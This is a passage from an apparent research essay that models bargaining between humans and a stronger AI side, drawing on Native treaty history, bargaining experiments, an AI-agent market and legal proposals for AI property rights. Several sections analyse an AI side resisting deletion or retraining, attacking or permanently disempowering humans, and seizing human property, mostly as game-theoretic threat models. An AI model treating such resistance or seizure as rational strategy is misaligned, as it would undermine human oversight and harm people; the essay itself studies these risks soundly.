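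In exchange for the Black Hills, the government promised to feed the Sioux until they could support themselves, and it spent at least $43 million doing so over the following decades. This was more than the land's market value in 1877, but Congress had not expected the spending to last so long. The money supported people who had lost their means of living, much as stronger AI systems might keep people alive without leaving them any independence.

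### Courts run by the stronger side

The case that settled how far Congress could go in overriding treaties concerned the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache in present-day Oklahoma. An 1867 treaty required three-quarters of their adult men to approve any sale of reservation land, the same protection given to the Sioux. In 1892, 456 men signed an agreement to give up the reservation in return for individual plots and $2 million. The government would open the rest of the land to settlers, including about 2.15 million acres suitable for farming or grazing. The payment came to about 93 cents for each of those acres.

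The federal agent certified that the three nations had 562 adult men, so the agreement's 456 signatures would have been enough. The Interior Department later counted 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. The nations said that interpreters had misled them about the price. In 1899 a council attended by 571 men, more than had signed, protested the agreement. The nations lobbied Congress for more grazing land and got 480,000 acres to use in common, but Congress approved the agreement in 1900 without asking them to vote on its changes.

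Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but the president opened the land to settlers while the appeal was pending. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the three nations. It held that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation, and that courts could not examine Congress's motives or check whether enough people had signed. Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *American Constitutionalism* that the Court treated the United States as the ultimate owner of the land.

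Lone Wolf had a signed treaty, a clear breach and a functioning court, but the court belonged to the United States, the other party to the treaty. Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90% between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*. In 1955 a federal commission awarded the three nations $2 million for land taken illegally.

The Sioux waited longer. Congress did not let them sue over the Black Hills until 1920, and they lost their first case in 1942. They kept lobbying and returned to court, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of the land's 1877 value, $17.1 million, plus interest at 5% a year. The Court held that judges need not presume Congress had acted in good faith, but it left Congress the power to take treaty land if it paid.

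Simple interest for 103 years brought the total to about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought it to about $2.6 billion. The award would have done little to deter the original breach. To a government that discounted the future at 5% a year, a guaranteed payment of $105 million in 1980 would have been worth about $690,000 in 1877, or 4% of the land's value.

The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. The unclaimed fund has grown to more than $2 billion, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

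### Weaker parties that kept or regained their rights

Some old treaty promises became valuable again. When Congress stopped making treaties in 1871, it agreed to honour the roughly 368 it had already ratified, according to *1871* in American Indian magazine. In treaties of the 1850s, nations in present-day Washington State had given up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places. The state later arrested their members for fishing there. In the 1960s, some members fished openly to provoke arrests and draw attention to the treaties. In 1974, a federal judge ruled that the nations were entitled to up to half of the catch, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979.

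In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in Oklahoma still existed for purposes of federal criminal law, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. Two years later the Court gave the state more power to prosecute crimes on reservations. Neither ruling returned privately owned land, and Congress could still change the law.

The later enforcement of some treaties counts against the idea that a weak party's terms must always get worse. The nations had not regained the military strength they had in the 1780s, but they had survived as organised communities that could sue, and judges were willing to enforce the written promises made to them. An agreement that the stronger side ignores for a century may still be worth having if the weaker side survives and the stronger side's institutions change. Humans could not benefit from such a change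 if AI systems had eliminated them.

Small states such as Liechtenstein and San Marino are another kind of counterexample, because they have kept their independence beside neighbours that could easily defeat them. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868, and San Marino, with about 34,000 people, is surrounded by Italy.

A weak state can win a dispute with a stronger one if it controls something that matters to others. In the 1970s Iceland, which had no army, demanded that British trawlers stay out of waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast. It cut the trawlers' nets and threatened to close a NATO base that the United States used to watch Soviet submarines. That threat gave Iceland more leverage than anything it could do to Britain directly, and Britain accepted the new limit in 1976.

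A list of the small states that exist today leaves out many that stronger states absorbed. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, and the Soviet Union absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. Luxembourg survived two German occupations because other powers defeated Germany, and Kuwait regained its independence in 1991 because a coalition drove Iraq out. Small states often survive because a conqueror would gain little or because other strong states would object. Native nations similarly benefited from rivalry among stronger powers while Britain, France and Spain competed for influence in North America. Humans might benefit in the same way if rival AI systems each wanted to stop the others from taking everything, but not if all the strong systems were on one side.

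### What the comparison leaves out

Disease killed large numbers of Native people after Europeans arrived, regardless of the terms of any treaty. This makes it hard to tell how much of the nations' decline came from bargaining. Progress in AI could also shift the balance of power, whatever the two sides had agreed, but it would do so by strengthening AI systems without necessarily harming humans.

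Settlers also wanted land to live on and farm, so nearly every good acre that a Native nation held was one they could not have. AI systems would compete with people for electricity and building sites but would not need land for farming. The competition might be less direct, at least until AI industry had grown enough to use most of the land. But the settler population took 90 years to grow about thirteenfold, while AI systems can copy themselves as fast as hardware becomes available.

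Native nations' leverage also depended on whether newcomers needed their labour. Early fur traders needed Native hunters, but farmers who wanted the land had little use for its owners' work. As long as AI systems need human labour, the fur trade may be the closest comparison. The later treaties are a better guide to what could happen if AI systems stopped needing it.

Both sides in North America were also human. They could marry, trade and learn each other's languages, and some American judges and voters came to believe that their country had acted wrongly. AI systems with no concern for people might never have such doubts. But sympathy did not reliably protect Native land. Many supporters of the Allotment Act of 1887, which divided reservations into private plots, thought individual ownership would help Native people prosper. Neville and Anderson report that Native nations held 138 million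 acres when allotment began and had lost about 60% of that land by 1934. AI systems that cared about people but misunderstood what was good for them could do similar damage.

The nearly 600 documents test the theory less well than the same number of independent cases would, because the United States was the stronger party in most of them and its growth affected them all. A different stronger party might have kept more of its promises. Humans could also still halt AI development, whereas no Native leader could decide how fast the American population grew.

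## What bargaining experiments show about weak parties

In a laboratory, researchers can strengthen one person's bargaining position and leave everything else the same. They can't isolate the effect of bargaining strength in historical treaties, because too much else changed at the same time. Their experiments test two claims behind the argument about humans and AI systems. One is that a party's share rises and falls with its disagreement point. The other is that an expected shift in power can prevent a deal that would have suited both sides.

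### How closely shares follow disagreement points

Suppose two people can split £10 if they agree, but will get fallbacks of £4 and £1 if they don't. Agreeing makes them £5 better off together. The Nash solution gives each person their fallback plus half of that gain, which comes to £6.50 and £3.50. If the weaker person's fallback rose to £2, the split would be £6 and £4. Each extra pound of fallback should bring its owner 50p and cost the other person 50p. These two effects, 0.5 each, add up to 1, which counts as a full response.

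People usually respond less to changes in their fallbacks than theory predicts. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich review an experiment they published in 2013, in which fallbacks varied at random from 5% to 45% of the prize. An extra pound of fallback brought its owner only about 20p when each person made a single demand, and about 30p when the two could exchange offers. Counting the effect on the other person as well, the response was about 40% of the predicted size in the first game and 60% in the second. Practice and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. Dislike of risk does not explain the weak response, because in standard models it leaves the predicted response unchanged or makes it larger.

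In the 2013 experiment, an even split was always better for both people than no agreement. Anbarci and Feltovich wanted their 2017 study to include cases in which one person would lose money by accepting half. They recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, mostly students, to bargain in pairs over £10. Before bargaining, each person spent five minutes converting letters into numbers and earned a fallback of 15p per completed word. One person in each pair got shorter words, though neither knew this, and in about a quarter of pairs that person earned a fallback of more than £5.

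Half of the subjects made a single demand at the same time as their partner, and both got what they asked for only if the demands added up to £10 or less. The other half had two minutes to exchange offers. The table shows how much the agreed shares changed with the fallbacks, where 1 is the full change that theory predicts.

| Fallbacks | Single demands | Two minutes of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Both below half of the prize | 0.25 | 0.68 |
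| One above half of the prize | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Only the last figure, 0.87, was statistically compatible with a full response.

Even splits account for much of this pattern. When both fallbacks were below half, 54% of the agreements in the single-demand game and 42% in the game with offers were exactly even. When one fallback was above half, those figures fell to 5% and 8%. Subjects often settled for half when they could have held out for somewhat more, but rarely when they could get more than half by walking away.

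The weaker person didn't gain much from this restraint. In the game with offers, the stronger person's fallback averaged 43% of the prize and the weaker person's 26%. In theory, the weaker person would then get about 41.5%, and in actual agreements they got 44% on average.

In the earlier example, the AI side has a 95% chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a tenth of the resources, so its fallback is 0.855. An even split would give it over 40% less than it could expect from fighting. If it behaved like the subjects in Aberdeen, humans would get very little more than the bargaining models predict.

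Some people have been more generous than this. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which many pairs split the money evenly even though one person could have had about 80% of it without any agreement. But those subjects bargained face to face and both had to sign a record of the result, so they may have cared what the other person thought of them. In a later experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, people used a strong position more fully if they had earned it and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable, and the instructions had the larger effect.

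### Whether people fight before they grow weaker

The commitment problem is harder to test, because subjects have to care about rounds they have not reached yet. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), used a game that closely matches the position of humans facing a stronger AI side. One player proposes how to split $1, and the other either accepts or forces a lottery. The winner of the lottery takes the whole dollar in that round and every later one, and both players pay 20 cents. The responder knows that its chance of winning the lottery is 70% in the first round and 30% from the second round on.

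After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a 30% chance of another round for half of the 72 subjects and a 70% chance for the other half. The table compares the responder's expected payoff from fighting immediately with the value of the best possible first offer, the whole dollar. The last column gives results from the second half of each session, when subjects had some experience.

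| Chance of another round | Value of fighting at once | Value of accepting the whole dollar | Predicted refusals | Actual refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.80 | $1.07 | None | 51% |
| 70% | $2.13 | $1.56 | All | 63% |

When the game was likely to continue, even the most generous offer could not make up for the weak position that would follow, as in Powell's condition for war. When the game was likely to end soon, an offer of about 73 cents should have been enough to keep the peace.

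The results differed in the predicted direction, but by 12 percentage points instead of the predicted 100, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Low offers caused some of the unexpected fights. Proposers in the short game offered an average of only 63 cents, and a responder did better by refusing that amount. When offers were at least 70 cents, responders refused 35% of them in the short game and 61% in the long one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

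Both kinds of mistake matter for bargaining between humans and AI systems. Many pairs fought when a deal would have been better for them, and more than a third of responders in the long game accepted a first offer even though they could have expected more from fighting. People facing a stronger AI side might likewise concede without fighting when the model predicts they would resist.

Players moved closer to the theory as they gained experience. In the first half of each session, responders refused 55% of all offers in the short game and 54% in the long one. When offered at least 70 cents, they already refused more often in the long game (43%) than in the short one (24%), and that gap widened in the second half. Tingley also ran the long game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture refused about 9 percentage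 points more often, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less often to 25 points more often. Humanity would not get to practise bargaining against a stronger AI side, so the beginners' results may be the better guide.

An experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, which Tingley cites, used a different game and also found more conflict when the players had a longer future ahead of them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer future usually has the opposite effect because it gives players more reason to cooperate.

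Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, studied a slower shift in strength. Two players shared a prize equally in each of 21 rounds unless one challenged the other. A challenge shrank the prize, cost the challenger an extra amount, and split the rest according to the players' strength. The rising player's strength grew from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal steps while the established player's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. Challenging paid only at a strength of 0.59 or more, so the established player should have challenged in the first eight rounds and the rising player in the last eight.

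In this game nobody has a reason to strike early, because a challenge settles only the current round. The game tests whether people use strength while they have it, and whether that depends on how the prize is changing. The prize stayed at 20,000 tokens in one version, grew from 10,000 to 30,000 in another, and shrank from 30,000 to 10,000 in a third. The theory made the same prediction for all three, but conflict was most common when the prize was shrinking and least common when it was growing. Conflict was significantly less common than predicted only in the growing version. The rising player challenged more often than predicted when the prize was constant or shrinking.

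If AI makes the economy grow quickly, this result is somewhat encouraging. In the experiment, though, peace always gave both players half of the growth. People whose share was falling might not feel that they were in the growing version of the game, even if the economy was growing. Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which players dislike challenging and repay good treatment. An AI side might do neither.

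### When the poorer side fights harder

In Fearon's model of territorial bargaining, the odds of winning a war depend on what each side holds. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1991 that they also depend on how much of its resources each side chooses to put into the fight. A poorer side often has reason to put in a larger fraction, because it has less to gain from peaceful production and more to gain from taking what others have. The gap between it and its richer opponent can then narrow, which Hirshleifer called the *paradox of power*.

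*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, works through a simple version. Two sides compete for a prize, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the richer side has 200 to spend. The table shows what each side does when it responds as well as it can to the other.

| Poorer side's resources | Poorer side spends | Richer side spends | Poorer side's chance of winning | Poorer side's expected gain | Richer side's expected gain |
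|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 9 | 9 | 21 | 30% | 21 | 49 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 81 |

In the first row, the richer side could easily outspend its opponent, but the extra spending would not be worth it. Doubling its spending from 25 to 50 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 67%, which is worth about 17 but costs another 25. If the poorer side has exactly 25, it spends everything, while the richer side spends an eighth of its 200. On average, the poorer side ends with 50 and the richer side with 225, so the ratio between them falls from 8:1 to 4.5:1.

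The effect weakens when the poorer side has resources worth less than a quarter of the prize, because that side runs out before it can match the richer side's spending. A difference in skill can also outweigh the effect. If the prize is worth 100 and each unit the richer side spends is four times as effective, both sides spend 16 and the richer side wins 80% of the time. After subtracting spending, the expected gains are 64 for the richer side and 4 for the poorer side.

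The paradox also depends on the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a difference in effort affects the result. According to *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008), the richer side pulls further ahead only when decisiveness is high enough. In the second row of the table, spending of 9 against 21 gives the poorer side a 30% chance of winning. If the odds depended on the squares of those amounts, its chance would be about 16%.

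The same three researchers had tested the idea earlier in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998). Their 24 experiments with 279 subjects supported the paradox. Subjects' choices were much closer to those of self-interested players than to the cooperative choices that would have earned the group the most. Pairs who stayed together for many rounds moved only a little towards cooperation.

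That finding matters for bargaining with AI systems because it does not depend on either side being fair. A poorer side that fights hard makes conflict worse for a selfish opponent, which improves the poorer side's disagreement point. However, AI progress could bring all three conditions that defeat the paradox: humans with few resources left, an AI side that uses each unit of effort more effectively, and weapons or cyberattacks that turn a small lead into a decisive one.

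At present the AI side would be the poorer party. Humans spend most of their resources on food, housing and other things they want, while an AI side preparing for a conflict could put nearly all of its resources into it. The paradox therefore helps the AI side until humans have lost most of what they hold, and only then does it help humans.

In the model, a weak party also cannot save money by disarming, because if neither side spent anything on the contest, either one could win almost the whole prize with a tiny effort. Humans who wanted to keep a share in this way would have to go on paying for the means to fight, even during a long peace.

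### When stronger and weaker AI agents negotiate

All of these experiments used human subjects, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) AI agents did the bargaining. In December 2025 the company set up a market where 69 of its employees could trade their own belongings, such as a snowboard and a broken folding bike. An AI model interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

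Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees did not know that the models differed. They later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

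People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals each than people with a Haiku agent. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the runs. Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

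The people Haiku represented barely noticed that they had done worse. Employees rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. They also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made, without knowing which model was behind each set. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Some of the 11 may have preferred the Haiku result because they liked the things it bought them, since the two agents made different trades.

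Agents in this market could not threaten each other. An agent that failed to reach a deal kept its item or its money, whichever model it ran on, so Opus did not start with a better disagreement point. Its advantage came from bargaining skill, the p in the Nash formula. The experiment compared two existing models from one company, so it does not show how large the gap in skill would be between people and a far more capable system.

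The agents' ability mattered more than how hard they were told to bargain. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard sold their goods for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. Hard bargaining did not make goods significantly more likely to sell or get buyers a significantly lower price.

People who lost an eighth of the price in every trade and thought each trade fair would have no reason to resist, whereas in Fearon's account of gradual loss, humans see every demand and judge correctly whether to accept it. People could close the gap by using an agent as capable as the other side's, as everyone did in the all-Opus runs, but this would help only if the agent really worked for its owner.

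### Whether AI systems would share human ideas of fairness

Anbarci and Feltovich suggest two reasons why people settle on even splits. They may care about fairness, or they may see half as the obvious share to agree on when any other would start an argument. An AI system could learn the convention of splitting evenly from human writing without caring about fairness.

Project Deal hints that current models have learned at least the convention of splitting the difference. In one run, the seller of a bike asked for about $75 and the buyer offered $55. The seller's agent proposed the midpoint, and they settled on $65. One agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online.

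Splitting the difference does not protect a weak bargainer, however, because the middle depends on where each side starts. If the bike's seller had opened at $95 and the buyer had still offered $55, the middle would have been $75. When the agents sold a lab-grown ruby, Opus opened at $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid against one another, while Haiku opened at $40 and accepted $35.

Human ideas of fairness could also help humans against an AI side that had none, because people sometimes refuse a bad offer even when refusing costs them money. Anbarci and Feltovich cite a 2003 experiment in which one player could demand 80% of a sum and the other could accept or leave both with nothing. The second player refused that demand much more often when the first could have asked for an even split instead. A selfish AI side that expected such refusals would have reason to offer more, as long as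 it would lose something if humans refused.

But refusing is easy when only a few pounds are at stake, and people can get used to bad offers. *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?* reports an experiment with a similar game, in which the players started with large and very unequal sums. They cared about fairness at first, but as the rounds went on, the rich players became more selfish and the poor ones learned to put up with it. If people also learned to put up with selfish offers over many rounds of bargaining with AI systems, the systems would learn that they could safely offer less.

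## Whether property law or binding promises could hold AI systems to early terms

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live alongside far more capable AI systems much as people too old to work live on savings and rent among younger people who have no use for their labour. In Mohseni's summary of this view, the most important thing is a law that all parties accept, whatever their values. Humans could then retire on income from what they own.

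Property law that bound AI systems would let humans keep what they won in a bargain after they lost their bargaining power. But retired people keep their property because courts and police protect it, and AI systems that could overpower the courts would need their own reason to leave human property alone. One proposed reason is that they would gain more by trading with humans than by taking their property. Another is that each system would fear losing its own property next.

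### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Peter Salib, a law professor, worked with Goldstein on the argument from trade. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. The developer may delete or retrain the system at will, and the state will back that decision. A company has reason to replace a system whose goals only partly match the company's. The system therefore has reason to resist, and because humans would retaliate against a limited attack, it has reason to disempower them permanently.

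The table gives their illustrative payoffs. A human "attack" includes shutting the systems down or retraining them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI side alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI side attacks | 1,000 each | AI side 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI side leaves humans alone | AI side 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI side gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if both held back. Threatening the AI side with punishment would not change its choice, because punishment can't make a system that already expects deletion any worse off.

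A contract not to fight would also fail, because if the AI side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case, and there might be no humans alive to sue.

A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under favourable assumptions. Suppose humans kept making the AI side work for them but treated it better, so that whatever it gained came out of their share. The AI side would obey if it got more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone if they kept more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, 1,500 for the AI side and 3,500 for humans would satisfy both. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, that would be the total to divide, and no division could give both sides enough.

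Ordinary contracts can benefit both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without a court, the buyer could take the design and withhold the computing time, so neither side would risk the deal. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side then gets a payoff of 1. If courts enforce contracts, neither side gains by cheating, and each gets 3 from a completed deal. Each deal is small enough for an ordinary court to handle. For contracts to be worth anything to AI systems, they would also need the right to own what they earned and to sue people who damaged it.

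After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would rather keep trading.

### What the repeated deals have to be worth

In that calculation, a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. In reality, the AI side could probably keep its past earnings and attack as well. Then only future trade would give it a reason not to attack, so 1,667 completed deals would not protect humans if the AI side expected to need nothing more from them.

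Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which they think would generally only increase the number of deals needed. But if the AI side discounts the future enough, no number of deals is enough. Deals worth 3 in every round forever are worth 3/(1 − β) today, where β is the discount factor per round. This exceeds 5,000 only if β is above 0.9994.

The AI side also has to consider whether humans are about to attack. Let V be the value of future trade and q the chance that humans attack now. Offering to trade is worth (1 − q)V to the AI side, and attacking is worth 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q). When V is above 5,000, trading is better if:

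q < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000)

| Discount factor per round | Value of future trade | AI side trades if the chance of a human attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | It attacks in any case |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 83% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 96% |

These numbers are more demanding the less often the two sides trade. With one round a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 per round compounds to about 0.8 a year, so even a fairly impatient AI side would keep trading. If they traded only once a year, the AI side would have to value next year almost exactly as much as this one to keep trading.

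A shrinking market for human work has the same effect as impatience. Even a perfectly patient AI side would attack if the value of each deal fell steadily by more than 0.06% a round, which is about 20% a year with daily rounds.

Even when trade is valuable enough, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only one that held back. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help both sides expect peace. They would grant AI systems the rights early, while the systems were still weak and humans could force them to work. Humans would lose something by giving up that advantage, so doing it would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

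Some evidence from human conflicts supports the argument. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each group still had something to offer the other.

### Systems that need nothing from humans

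Salib and Goldstein make an exception for systems so strong that they "may simply not need anything from humans" and would risk nothing by attacking them. If the first systems considered for legal rights were that strong, granting the rights would make no difference. Trade in resources alone would protect humans only until the AI side had bought what it wanted, so lasting protection depends on human work staying valuable.

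They think human labor could stay valuable for a long time, depending on what limits the AI side's growth. Suppose an AI system needs an hour of chip time and one unit of energy to direct a repair robot, while a person doing the same repair needs no advanced chips but uses five units of energy for food and heating. If an hour of chip time is worth 100 and a unit of energy is worth 1, the robot's repair uses resources worth 101 and the person's uses resources worth 5. If chips are plentiful and energy is scarce, so that an hour of chip time is worth 1 and a unit of energy is worth 100, the robot's repair still uses resources worth 101, but the person's uses resources worth 500. The AI side would then do better to take the energy for itself.

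Salib and Goldstein suggest that very capable AI systems might end the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. The systems might then be short of chips again and have a reason to hire people. But they might also learn to do the repairs with fewer chips, and nothing in the argument guarantees which would happen first.

Legal rights could also postpone a war until humans had no chance of winning it. AI systems that could own property might use their earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once they no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, courts would base fines on how much it helped a system become ungovernable.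 Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to reproduce without oversight.

Fines can deter a system only while it would lose more by fighting the court than by paying them. To keep conflict harmful to AI systems, Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans lost control. People can manage without the newest chips more easily than AI systems can. The threat might also be easier to believe than a promise to shut down the power grid, because nobody would have to decide to carry it out after a defeat. But it would stop working once AI systems could disable the device or already had enough chips.

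### Whether AI systems would fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) thinks AI systems might respect human property even after human work had lost all its value. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would then feel safe. People who feared being next would stop working and investing, leaving less for anyone to buy.

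AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans alone, even if they did not care about humans, trade with them or fear their resistance.

This fear could protect human property only up to a certain share. Suppose humans own a fraction h of everything and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems seize the human part and divide it in proportion to what each already has, their total holdings rise from 1 − h to 1. Suppose the seizure also creates a probability r that each system will later lose everything itself. Their expected total is then 1 − r, which is more than the 1 − h they started with only if r is less than h.

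Alaska has less than 1% of American wealth, so a 1% risk of being next to lose everything would deter the other states from seizing its wealth. If humans owned half of everything, each AI system would need to see at least a 50% risk of being next to be deterred from seizing the human share. Economic damage would add to the deterrent. If the seizure also destroyed a fifth of all wealth and each system's risk of being next were 5%, the systems together would expect to keep 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the original total, so they would be deterred from seizing a human share of up to 0.24.

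Assadi's evidence for such damage includes Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and eliminated private trade. The results were so bad that Lenin reversed course within a few years. But a civil war was also wrecking the economy, so this case does not show how much of the collapse came from the loss of property rights.

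If AI systems feared that seizing human property would put their own at risk, that fear would protect a small human share much better than a large one. This is a problem for early terms that leave humans most of what they have. But the human share could become small without any seizure. If humans owned 90% of everything today, the economy grew tenfold and AI systems owned all the new wealth, humans would own 9%. A one-in-ten risk of losing their own property would then be enough to deter AI systems from seizing the human share.

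### Whether the line could exclude only humans

AI systems would have no reason to fear losing their own property next if they could agree on a rule that took property from humans and protected everyone else. Assadi considers three such rules. Under the first, only a single superintelligent system would have property rights. If that system could defeat everyone else by itself, it would not need their trust. This could happen if AI systems rapidly improved their own software until one was far ahead. Assadi gives such a software explosion a 5% to 10% chance, because developers could not add chips or collect new data fast enough to sustain it. The acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic is a reason to raise that estimate, although faster progress does not by itself mean that one system will get far ahead of the others.

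The second rule would protect only systems with superhuman skill at coordinating. Assadi answers that large differences in skill do not usually lead to robbery. Amazon can organise hundreds of thousands of people, but it does not take the stock of a man selling ice cream alone on a beach. AI systems would also have trouble trusting one another. They might share their source code, but neural networks are too opaque for the code to prove what a system will do.

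But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a state stronger than either of them. The comparison shows that differences in skill are harmless while someone else enforces the law, but not what would happen if the most skilled parties also enforced it.

The third rule would protect all AI systems because they are AI systems. Assadi doubts that they would divide the world into AI systems and humans. Most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and AI systems that had worked for years in mixed organisations might form coalitions with people in them. AI systems would be more likely to make this division if they had no rights, because they would all share a grievance. Assadi points to slave revolts such as the one in Haiti, where the country's first ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

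Lines can also move after people agree to them. Assadi cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began targeting Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

But some lines between protected and unprotected owners have held well enough for the protected ones. The United States broke treaties and took most Native land while settlers' own titles remained fairly secure. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was a mistake even on selfish grounds, since it gave other Native nations less reason to trust American offers and made the wars more expensive. That added expense came from the nations' ability to fight back, not from settlers' fear for their own farms, so it is weak evidence that such fear would protect humans.

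Assadi accepts that the danger depends on how humans and AI systems meet. Humans would be most at risk if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems suddenly confronted them, as Europeans confronted the Tasmanians around 1800. If many kinds of AI system joined the economy gradually, no obvious line would separate those with rights from those without.

### Systems that never become obsolete

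An AI system has the most reason to fear a precedent for taking humans' property if it expects to become obsolete itself. Most AI systems today are replaced by better ones within a few years, so one that wanted to keep its savings would have reason to defend the property of those who can no longer compete. Assadi does not discuss systems that could keep upgrading themselves and never fall behind.

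Suppose humans hold 5% of all property. Older AI systems think that seizing it would give them a 30% chance of losing everything, but the leading system puts its own risk at 1%. The leader would gain by robbing the humans, even though the older systems would do better to defend them. Human property would be safe only if the older systems could make the leader lose more than it gained. They could threaten to stop trading with it, for example, but that would work only while the leader needed something from them.

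The older systems might also prefer to defend a rule that protected obsolete AI systems but not humans. They would have reason to include humans only if they doubted that the narrower rule would hold.

Mohseni replies more generally to the idea that law could replace alignment. Laws that still bound AI systems after humans had lost their leverage would protect humans, but something would have to enforce them. Mohseni argues that this would be either another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which would be a form of alignment. If the AI systems remained tools, the people who controlled them would decide how everyone else fared.

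Assadi describes an enforcer that protects humans for its own safety, without caring about them. This still fits Mohseni's model, because the damage other AI systems would do to a thief is a cost of conflict, like γ, and limits what humans can keep in the same way. Humans would not have to be able to do this damage themselves, but it would have to stay large compared with what they held.

Property rights might also affect how much AI systems care about people. Assadi argues that if AI systems could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only by training them to want to repay it. That would give companies a commercial reason to work on alignment. But this incentive would favour loyalty to the company, and a system could repay its developer without caring about anyone else.

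### What a binding promise has to do

Humans might instead ask the AI side to bind itself before it grows stronger. A credible promise would spare both sides a wasteful halt to AI development. But the mechanism enforcing the promise would have to bind AI systems that might later be clever enough to defeat it.

One approach is to require the side making a promise to deposit something valuable, which it would lose if it broke its word. If the AI side could gain 40 units of output by cheating, it would have to deposit something worth more than 40 units to it, such as control of a chip plant, and keep it out of its own reach. The deposit would need to grow along with the gain from cheating. It would stop working as security once the AI side could take it back by force, so it could extend human leverage but not replace it.

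Timing matters because the two sides would bargain over the device's terms. Mohseni notes that a device built later would reflect the AI side's greater bargaining power. In the earlier example where continued development cut the human share from 0.55 to 0.14, a perfect device built afterwards would make the 0.14 share permanent.

Each side also needs to check that the other's offer is real. An AI system that received a generous offer might suspect a test meant to reveal its true goals. A developer could publicly promise never to use a fake negotiation as a trap, and keep that promise for years, so that later models could learn about its record from their training data. If it were caught breaking the promise even once, all its later offers would be harder to believe.

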